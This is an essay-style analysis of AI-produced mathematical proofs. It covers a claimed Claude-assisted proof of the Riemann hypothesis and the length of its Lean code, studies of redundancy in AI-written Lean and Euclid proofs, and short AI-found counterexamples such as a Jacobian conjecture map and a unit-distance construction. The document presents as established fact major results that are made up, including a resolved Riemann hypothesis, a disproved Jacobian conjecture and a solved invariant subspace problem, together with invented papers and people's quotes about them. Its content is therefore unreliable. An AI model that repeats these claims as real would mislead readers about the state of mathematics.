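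Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts in place of multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for prime numbers because they aren't the zeros of a convenient polynomial. A theta lift turns one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function, like the modular forms in Wiles's proof) into another with different symmetries, using relatives of the theta function, 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …. To study the primes up to x, the proof applies about √x lifts one after another, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

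The clearest account of what the lifts achieve is by Baiying Liu of Purdue University, who wrote out a later and shorter version of the proof in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026). Leaving out nearly all the detail, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a large family of automorphic forms and apply a chain of m lifts, where m is about √x. The symmetries of the original forms come from matrices with at least x⁵ rows.
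2. Treat the results as vectors and consider the box they span. Its volume is at most the product of its edge lengths. Liu's limit on the square of the volume contains a factor of e⁻ᵐᴿ for each vector, where R is a rescaled version of the prime sum. The larger R is, the smaller the box has to be.
3. Show that the box can't be too small. Its squared volume is a nonzero algebraic number, and Liu controls its denominators. A nonzero fraction with denominator 10 is at least 1/10 in size, and a similar rule applies here.
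4. Compare the two limits. They are compatible only if m × R is no larger than the error terms in the estimates, so R is at most those errors divided by m.

Stepanov divided a degree by a multiplicity, and here the number of lifts takes the place of the multiplicity. The chain needs about √x lifts for the bound to reach the line at real part ½. If the errors stayed the same size, a chain of x^0.4 lifts would rule out only zeros with real part above 0.6.

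Nearly all the work goes into the errors and denominators. In Liu's text of about 700 pages, the lower limit on the volume takes about 230 pages and the deduction about zeros takes seven. The estimates use Galois representations, as Wiles's proof does. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

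### How much of the length was necessary?

Alpöge's note gave 250,000 pages as the length of a written version he had decided not to publish. Press reports, including TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), repeated the figure, which he later called a joke. Three days after the release, he explained that he finds big numbers "extremely hilarious". He had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable, so he generated a text from the Lean code and made it as long as possible. He also doubted that the argument needed most of what was in it: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end…" (quoted by Landymore).

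So one of the most widely quoted measures of this proof exaggerated a length that the proof's author had deliberately inflated. According to Alpöge, the written version began by explaining that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. A text padded in this way could reach 60,000 pages regardless of what its author understood.

The Lean code was serious, but it was also far longer than necessary. After its release, about two hundred volunteers began to tidy it up. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Fukui (2026) notes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the rewrite is about 150 times shorter than the original, even counting the rewrite's comments and blank lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all of them had accepted it after five hours.

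*Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the code to find out where the length went.

| | Original, November 20 | Volunteers' branch, November 25 | Rewritten proof, November 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 175,187 | 47,885 | 802 |
| Lines | 17.4 million | 14.6 million | 479,000 |
| Named declarations | 1,057,984 | 805,873 | 22,309 |
| Lines per named declaration | 16.4 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
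| Longest chain of files that use one another | Not measured | 147 | 47 |

The third column shows the readable edition after other people had begun to edit it. Sernau's team didn't shorten the proof by deleting unused parts. Takamatsu and colleagues found that the five main theorems depend on 95% of the declarations in the volunteers' branch. Deleting the rest would have removed only 2.8% of the lines in the branch's declarations. The new proof has fewer declarations, but they are no shorter, and only 47 of its 26,018 match one in the volunteers' branch. Nine of those 47 are the final theorems and the definitions needed to state them, which had to stay the same.

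That comparison matches text, so it can't show how much of the mathematics changed. According to the accompanying notes, the rewritten proof follows the original method but proves many steps by different arguments. The new code is also better organised, with a general library that never relies on the part specific to this proof. In the volunteers' branch, each of the seven main divisions of the code depended, directly or indirectly, on all the others.

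That branch was therefore longer than necessary mainly because its argument was indirect. Almost every lemma contributed to the conclusion, but a more direct argument made most of them unnecessary. The original may have contained more unused lemmas, since the volunteers had already removed about a quarter of its named declarations.

Detours suggest more strongly than dead ends do that an author doesn't understand a proof well. Here, though, they may show only that Alpöge and Claude were in a hurry. Alpöge described himself as "yoloing a lot", and he predicted in his note that the argument would become much simpler, probably very soon. Either way, most of the 17 million lines reflect the route he and Claude happened to take rather than how much reasoning the theorem requires.

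### Can people follow the argument?

Buzzard's remark that nobody yet knew why the theorem is true dates from November 24, and McBurnett takes it from The Register. The best written account then was a working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. He finished a 164-page version the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later.

Rubinstein's guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It also proves two other estimates that this step needs. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A reader of the guide could explain what the proof has to establish about the primes but would have to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

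Liu posted a written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 27 and within days extended it to Dirichlet L-functions in a text of about 700 pages. The text follows Sernau's version, but every step has either a written proof or a citation to the published literature, and none relies on the Lean code. Liu also used AI systems to draft the text and check the reasoning.

The successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that Liu's text is free of mistakes, because the Lean proof and the text are separate documents. Liu thanks a reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error. A similar problem had already arisen with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released did not correspond to its written proof.

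Still, 700 pages is within the range of long human proofs. It is longer than Feit and Thompson's proof and shorter than Aschbacher and Smith's 1,221-page classification of the quasithin groups. It also falls between the estimates of 310 and 1,300 pages from converting the compact edition's lines into pages, although Liu could cite many results that the Lean code had to prove.

Olga Holtz tried to reduce the argument to its essentials in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which she posted on December 2. She uses a sum over only the inert primes, which are those that don't factor in a chosen larger number system. If we allow the square root of −1, for example, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3 and 7 are inert. The choice of number system matters because the sum also depends on the zeros of a second L-function, and one of those could cancel the zeta zero that Holtz is trying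 to exclude. She shows that a suitable choice exists.

She then derives the Riemann hypothesis from a one-sided bound on an average of these sums at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Her derivation is short, but it leaves unproved one arithmetic bound, on the contribution from the construction's behaviour at individual primes. As in Rubinstein's guide, the gap is in the hard estimate rather than the deduction about zeros.

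Other mathematicians have started to build on the proof and teach it. On November 29, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently posted proofs that extend the result to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. Both proofs use theta lifts and determinants but handle the second family differently. On December 1, the mathematician Jack Thorne explained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to hundreds of people in Cambridge, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

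Buzzard's remark was fair when he made it but is less true now. I don't know of anyone who has read all of Liu's text and confirmed it, but the strategy is clear enough to explain, and the details fit into a document that a group of specialists could read. The argument is therefore probably not beyond human understanding, though the 17 million lines may be unreadable.

### What Alpöge's account tells us about Claude

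The most direct evidence that Claude understood the mathematics is Alpöge's note about their work, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he set up the right problem and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also writes that Claude left him in awe tens of times, and gives as one example Claude's suggestion that the chain of theta lifts should have length √X for a prime sum of length X.

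Claude's suggestion was good because it connects the lifts to their purpose in the proof. To make it, Claude needed to see that each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity. The length is easier to guess after that, because Stepanov's multiplicities are of order √q when he works with q numbers, and √X is the length that brings the bound to the line at ½. Alpöge makes much the same point when he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" The suggestion is evidence of understanding, but hardly of superhuman understanding, because an expert who understood the analogy could have made it too.

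It is also less clear who had the idea of the chain. Maier writes that Alpöge credits Claude with the whole idea of imitating multiplicity by a chain of lifts. But in the note, Alpöge says that earlier ideas "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and he credits Claude specifically with the length.

The result for Dirichlet L-functions is relevant because understanding a proof includes being able to extend it. But Alpöge says the method extends easily, and Liu's version supports this. The same estimates work for every Dirichlet L-function once the prime sum is restricted to primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by a suitable number. The method is therefore general, but extending it probably didn't require much more understanding than the original case.

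A more basic problem with using Alpöge's testimony as evidence of superhuman comprehension is that Claude has to be compared with the best experts on the mathematics. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, but he writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and much of it belongs to a branch of automorphic forms that he says he knows little about. Claude could surpass a brilliant mathematician outside his specialism without surpassing the specialists, and nobody has reported how it would compare with them.

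Alpöge also contributed a lot. He guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's reporting, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. His timeline for the proof runs from October 6 to November 16 and starts with a determinant version of Stepanov's method that OpenAI had just published, which he and Claude built on.

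We have only one participant's account of this collaboration, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Maier points out that the announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although Alpöge rejects any cynical reading of the timing. I see no sign that he was dishonest, and he quickly admitted that the 250,000 pages were a joke. But even an honest collaborator can struggle to remember who had which idea after six weeks of intense work.

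The difficulty of the theorem is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on his account. Weeks earlier, Terence Tao had predicted that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis together by 2050, as TechSpot reports. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. A correct proof so far ahead of those forecasts makes it more likely that Claude understands a good deal of number theory, and a 50-page proof would have been equally strong evidence of this.

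The proof would be weaker evidence of superhuman comprehension if Claude had found it by something like brute force. Tony Zador, who created *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and says he isn't a mathematician, thinks it looks that way. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than any person could. He also points out that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics.

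The second point looks right, since Liu could write out the proof using only established theory. But Tao had suggested in March that a problem like this would need either new mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and using theta lifts in place of multiplicity looks like a new connection. The four-step plan above is also more coherent than I would expect from blind search. Claude may well have searched extensively for ways to carry it out, which would fit the millions of lines of detours.

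Sernau's rewriting may be the best evidence that Claude understands the proof, because being able to shorten a proof is part of understanding it. Within five days of the release, his team and Claude had replaced almost all of the original lemmas, cut the number of declarations by a factor of more than 30 and separated the general theory from the argument specific to this theorem. But Anthropic hasn't said how the team and Claude divided the work or how many attempts it took. If Claude did most of it, the compact edition is stronger evidence of Claude's understanding than the 17 million lines are.

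## Are AI proofs longer than they need to be?

The original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than a hundred times longer than necessary, but it was only one proof, written in a hurry. Researchers have measured thousands of other AI proofs. Many are also longer than necessary, though usually by much less, and some of their length comes from Lean's tools rather than from the AI.

### Measuring waste in Lean proofs

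Aryal measured proof terms, the fully explicit versions that Lean's kernel checks. OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 Lean projects. He compiled a random sample of 96, about as many as his laptop could handle. After excluding proofs of fewer than 10 steps, he compared about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI with 143,000 from Mathlib.

The proofs are of different theorems, so comparing their lengths directly wouldn't show much. Aryal instead compared each proof with other versions of itself. Suppose a proof uses a 17-step argument three times, a 12-step argument three times, and 3 other steps. If every use is written out in full, the proof takes 51 + 36 + 3 = 90 steps.

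Suppose the author proves the 17-step argument once and gives it a name. Naming it takes one step, and so does each use of the name, so the argument accounts for 17 + 1 + 3 = 21 steps instead of 51. The proof shrinks from 90 steps to 60. Naming the 12-step argument as well would shrink it to 40.

Each of these changes shortens the proof by a third. A proof's realized compression is the share of the available shortening that its author achieved, on a scale where equal percentage cuts count equally. An author who names only the longer argument has made one of the two cuts, so the proof's realized compression is 50%.

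Aryal also measured two human research projects, one formalizing Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and the other a proof that a sphere can be turned inside out.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29 | 27 |
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realized compression, proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs with a named intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
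| Proofs that are longer with their named claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |

Naming a claim that is used only once, such as `hac` in the small theorem at the start, adds two steps and saves nothing. This explains the last row, which may look odd because naming a claim is supposed to save space.

Aryal describes many of OpenAI's intermediate claims as serving no purpose, which is a little harsh. The proofs never use 2% of them and use another 82% only once, but a claim used once can still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument. In Mathlib, 74% of named claims are also used only once. OpenAI's proofs differ from Mathlib's mainly in how many of them name any claims. Among proofs that do, naming claims lengthens about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of Mathlib's.

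The names that don't save space also add little length. Aryal's averages imply that removing them would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 5% and Mathlib's by about 1%.

### How much comes from automation?

A Lean author can leave routine steps to automatic tactics. One of them, `omega`, settles statements about whole-number arithmetic and writes a certificate, a detailed proof that its answer is right, into the proof term. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% of those in Mathlib.

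Certificates often contain repetition, and an author can't name a piece inside one. A proof with many certificates therefore gets a low score for realized compression even if its author organised everything else well. This explains part of the gap between 31% and 73%. Among proofs that call no automation, the gap is smaller but still substantial, at 55% against 86%.

Aryal concludes that OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. He also finds that, among proofs without automation, OpenAI's are no more compressible than Mathlib's, meaning that the best choice among the claims each proof's author named would shorten both by about as much.

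Both findings are limited evidence against the idea that AI proofs are inherently bloated. If we pick one project from each library at random, OpenAI's has the longer proofs 87% of the time. The figure falls to 73% if we count only proofs without automation, still well above the 50% we would expect if there were no difference. If we also count repeated pieces that the author never named, OpenAI's proofs without automation contain about 1.5 times as much removable repetition as Mathlib's.

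### Is Mathlib a fair standard?

Mathlib's reviewers shorten and reorganize proofs before they accept them. Contributors also state lemmas in a general form so that others can use them. Someone who formalizes a single research result has less reason to do either.

The human research projects are a fairer comparison in this respect, and their proofs are about as long as OpenAI's. They also leave a similar share of assumptions unused, 14% compared with 12% for OpenAI's. But they reuse arguments much better. Without automation, they realize 82% of the available compression, nearly as much as Mathlib. So the length may be typical of unpolished work, while the poor reuse looks more specific to AI. This is tentative because Aryal had only 11 human projects, all from two efforts.

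*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reached similar results by comparing four whole AI-generated libraries with three that people had written or reviewed. The AI-generated libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, against 0.21 to 0.64 in the others. The median proof was 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the others.

CSLib, written by humans, and CSLib Frontier, an AI-generated library that builds on it, both cover computer science. The median proof is 12 tokens long in CSLib and 34 in CSLib Frontier. But the two libraries also differ in size and purpose.

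How a proof is written seems to depend a good deal on its purpose. Mathlib's contributors also write and review an archive of one-off proofs, which they keep outside the main library. The archive has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, about the same as the two AI-generated libraries with the fewest. So people also write proofs in this style when they don't expect anyone to build on them.

Asher and Pellegrino also found that 14% to 37% of declarations in the AI-generated libraries are private, meaning that no other file can use them, compared with about 3% in the archive and 1% in Mathlib. This is likely to make later proofs longer, because an author who needs a private lemma in another file has to prove it again.

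### Shortening the proofs

The most direct way to show that a proof is too long is to find a shorter one. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do this. The model proposes shorter versions of a Lean proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model then tries to shorten the best valid ones further. It had up to 2,432 attempts per proof on two standard problem sets.

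The original proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2, an AI prover released in 2025. On miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, the average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition, it fell from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was 88% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench.

Gu and colleagues also shortened four proofs that another AI system, Seed-Prover, had written for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The longest went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, and the other three shrank by half or slightly more. These reductions are minimums, since more attempts might have found even shorter versions.

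A shorter Lean file isn't always a simpler proof, though. Some of the shortened versions took Lean much longer to check, usually because the model had replaced an argument that was quick to check with a short tactic that tries every case.

The amount of obvious waste also varies widely between AI systems. Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, used a program that works mainly by deleting unused claims and replacing long steps with short tactics. The program follows fixed rules and contains no language model. This is how much a single run removed:

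| Source of the proofs | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 6.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, 2025 Putnam competition | 2.6% |
| AxiomProver, 2025 Putnam competition | 1.3% |
| Aristotle, 2025 IMO | 0.3–0.5% |
| Mathlib | 0.27% |

Aristotle's proofs have almost as little of this kind of waste as Mathlib's. Yet Aryal found that 55% of the proofs he examined from the same Aristotle release were longer with their named claims than without. The two results are compatible because Bourigault's program deletes unused claims but keeps those used only once, which can also make a proof longer. Aryal's sample was also small, since only 29 proofs were long enough to count and still compiled with his version of Mathlib.

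The large reductions Gu and colleagues achieved can't be generalized to all AI proofs, because the original proofs were long and came from one prover, and the model shortening them could find a new argument. The Riemann proof also became shorter mainly through more direct arguments.

AI proofs haven't always been long. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) describes an early language-model prover for Lean. It proved 48% of a set of Mathlib theorems whose proofs it hadn't seen, and more than a third of its proofs were shorter than Mathlib's. The prover suggested one tactic at a time and searched for a sequence that worked, so it was best at finding short proofs. We wouldn't conclude from its shorter proofs that it understood those theorems better than a 2026 system that writes longer ones.

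### Rewriting Euclid

AI systems can be wordy outside Lean too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. The models could cite definitions, axioms and earlier propositions, but they couldn't see Euclid's proofs. The researchers compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation.

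| | Average words per proof | Citations to definitions and axioms | Proofs by a different route from Euclid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid, in Heath's translation | 314 | 13% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | About 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |

The model whose arguments were closest to Euclid's wrote by far the longest proofs, so its extra length must come mostly from how it wrote the arguments rather than which ones it chose. GPT-6 Astra used different arguments from Euclid's most often, but its proofs were only 19% longer than his.

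Li and colleagues describe the models' style as "building from the ground up". Where Euclid cites a proposition he has already proved, the models tend to cite the definitions and early results behind it. When a model took a different route from Euclid's, about half of its extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof also depended on, directly or indirectly.

One example is Proposition 18 of Book V. If a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid derives this by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The model went back to his definition of equal ratios, under which a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb whenever mc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than nd.

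The proposition can be checked directly from this definition. We have to compare m(a + b) with nb, and m(c + d) with nd:

- If n is at most m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is greater than nd.
- If n is more than m, subtract mb from both sides of the first comparison and md from both sides of the second. That leaves ma against (n − m)b, and mc against (n − m)d. These two comparisons give the same result because a is to b as c is to d.

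This is a good proof, and arguably better than Euclid's, which assumes that a certain fourth magnitude exists. Working from definitions can be a sign of understanding, because it shows that the author doesn't need the earlier propositions.

But a mathematician normally cites an established result because it saves work and often shows what matters in the argument. Li and colleagues suggest that the models treat everything on the list of permitted citations as equally useful. If so, the models may be worse than mathematicians at judging which results are worth building on, which would fit the poor reuse that Aryal found in Lean. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations hardly changed.

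The figures of 40% and 13% probably exaggerate the difference in reasoning, because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath's text often leaves the axioms unstated. About 68% of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed the same argument as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited. The experiment covers only one ancient textbook, so it can't show how the models use established results in modern research. It also didn't test whether the models could explain why a proposition is true.

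### Do training and grading reward length?

Gu and colleagues point out that provers like Goedel-Prover-V2 are rewarded for producing a correct proof. A proof with fifty unnecessary lines gets the same reward as one with none, so training does not discourage them. This alone could explain a lot of waste, even if nothing in training favours length.

Some training favours longer answers. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during such training. A modified method also greatly improved the model's answers but left their average length at 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer answers. These results are for chat answers, not proofs.

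The evidence is less clear for training that rewards only correct answers. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO lengthens wrong answers because the penalty for each token is smaller when an answer has more tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this effect is not very significant in GRPO. *Cliff* (2026) calculates that GRPO favours longer answers only if the model's correct answers are already longer than its incorrect ones.

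If that calculation is right, the effect on proofs depends on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models' correct proofs tended to be shorter than their proofs overall, but for several of the strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, the correct proofs were longer on average. The longest proof in the study, at 2,045 lines, was incorrect.

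AI graders can also overrate long or polished writing. *MMReview* (2025) found that AI reviewers tended to give longer research papers higher scores, in a way that didn't match human reviewers' judgements. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 proofs on which an AI grader disagreed most with people, and found that 80% were well presented but contained a fundamental error. The second finding is evidence of a preference for polish rather than length, but a system trained to score well with such a grader could easily learn to write more than it needs to. Lean doesn't reward length or polish, so this can't directly explain the length of formal proofs.

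Some models also write wordier proofs than others, and this has little to do with ability. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) collected informal solutions to 382 competition problems and used an AI model to shorten them as much as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions, partly because it kept restating the goal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise solutions and was also more accurate than Gemini, but across all the models, accuracy and conciseness were only weakly related.

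Petrov and colleagues found that a strong instruction to be brief made nearly all the models much more concise but lowered their accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points. Some models skipped steps that the proof needed. A gentler instruction lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. So some of the extra text was removable, but a model told to be brief may also remove necessary parts of the proof.

### How much of the length is waste?

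The studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single percentage. For OpenAI's Lean proofs, the best estimate from Aryal's figures is that automation writes about a third of the steps and named claims that don't save space add about 5%. Lean needs some proof of each fact the certificates establish, so they aren't exactly waste, but their length mostly reflects how the tactic works.

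Style can affect the length of informal proofs much more. It probably accounts for most of the difference between Claude Fable 5.1's 702 words and Euclid's 314, and for about 70% of the words in Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions. Gu and colleagues achieved reductions of 57% and 88%, but many of the shortened proofs may use a different argument, so these figures can't be used as estimates of the effect of style.

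Unnecessary steps are only weak evidence that a system doesn't understand its proof. A system that understands the argument may still leave them in if its training never rewarded removing them. People also leave in unnecessary steps. In the human research projects, 26% of proofs are longer with their named claims than without, and it would be strange to conclude that the mathematicians didn't understand their own proofs.

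A lack of waste also does not show that a system understands its proof. Bourigault's program has no understanding of the mathematics, yet it removed a fifth of the text from Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs by following fixed rules. Waste would be stronger evidence that a system lacks understanding if the system had tried hard to find a shorter argument and failed where a human expert succeeded.

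## Are the most original AI results the longest ones?

The Riemann and Fermat proofs are very long, but some of the AI results that most surprised mathematicians in 2026 are very short, and one fits in a social media post. To tell whether longer results are more original, we need to know where each result's main idea came from. Knowing how quickly other people understood the idea also helps, since an idea that mathematicians can explain within days isn't beyond human comprehension.

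### Two short counterexamples

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture, which comes from a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first.

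On July 19, 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The last polynomial, for example, gives 0 at the first point, 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 at the third. The rest of the check is a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, carried out the check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, by July 20, and others did so in Lean the same day.

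Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials" (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 2026). But trying polynomials at random would almost certainly not have produced this map. Terence Tao notes that the determinant of such a map could have over a thousand terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel (What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients between them.

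Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained that AI gives the "how" without the "why", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Tao published an explanation the same day. It starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial usually factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = (t − 1) × (t² − 5t + 6)
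- (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = (t − 2) × (t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = (t − 3) × (t² − 3t + 2)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if we know roughly which pair we started with, we can recover it exactly, because a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly and we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. The map is therefore reversible near every point but not as a whole, which is what a counterexample requires.

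The difficulty is that a counterexample has to start from ordinary three-dimensional space, not from a set of pairs of polynomials. Tao writes each pair as az + bw and cz² + dzw + ew², and imposes two conditions. The first, a²e − abd + b²c = 1, keeps the two polynomials from sharing a root and fixes their scale. The second, ad + bc = 1, fixes one coefficient of their product.

Two conditions on five numbers leave a three-dimensional shape, but it could easily be too twisted to count as ordinary space. If a isn't 0, we can choose b and c freely and solve for d and e. If a is 0, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. So each value of a gives a plane of solutions, and Tao shows that these planes fit together into ordinary space. He calls this a miracle and doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

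Other mathematicians were extending the result before Tao explained it. Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by July 20, according to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). On July 23 Speyer gave another explanation, in which the three preimages of a point correspond to the three lines through it that touch a certain curve. A week later Gao generalised this picture to higher dimensions, with help from Claude. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) had collected facts true of every possible counterexample.

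Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he uses the fact that no polynomial in an invertible map can factor. The last polynomial in Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). Van den Essen started from a similar polynomial, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two others to go with it, making the simplest choice at each step. After a few pages of algebra, he arrived at essentially the same map as Alpöge's.

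So a route that needed only elementary mathematics had been available all along, though van den Essen had the advantage of knowing that a counterexample existed. Even after seeing it, he assumed at first that one containing the still simpler polynomial x + x²y was too much to hope for, but there is one.

The map is original, since specialists had looked for 87 years without finding such a map. It is much weaker evidence that Claude understood why the map works. Van den Essen found it unclear how Alpöge and Claude had discovered the map, and people supplied the published explanations.

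Another short counterexample concerns invariant subspaces. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that an operation maps into itself, as a rotation of a globe maps its axis into itself. For decades nobody knew whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space.

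On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. It is too early to say how original specialists will find the idea, but the paper is only five pages long.

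### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and he used a square grid to get a large number. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Four of them are 5 steps away along a row or column. The other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

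Finer grids with carefully chosen spacing give more pairs, and the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Its proof, like Erdős's grid, uses number theory. If we treat the grid points as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the number of neighbours depends on how primes such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) factor. An obvious way to improve on Erdős is to use more and more primes in a larger number system.

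In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the number theorist Will Sawin explains that with any fixed number system of the right kind, the method gives the same bound Erdős had. Mathematicians who tried the method this way would therefore have seen no sign that a larger system was better.

The AI kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. As the system grows, a suitable prime splits into more and more factors, which produces a rapidly increasing supply of numbers of size 1. The method works only if another quantity, the discriminant, doesn't grow too fast. Number theorists already knew from work by Golod and Shafarevich that there are towers of number systems that meet this condition. The number of pairs grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + ε. In one explicit version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive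 ε refutes the conjecture.

Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier papers. People had already used growing number systems to construct codes and pack spheres, but using them for distances in the plane was new. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

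Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, thinks several unlikely things had to happen together. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough class field theory to finish. The AI's reasoning fits this explanation. Arul Shankar, who read it, says the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. The model moved quickly through many different ideas until it reached the crucial one, and then worked methodically towards the proof.

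Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who spent time on the AI's solution would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one. If she is right, the AI tried something the experts had no particular reason to try, and its success doesn't show that it understood the mathematics better than they did.

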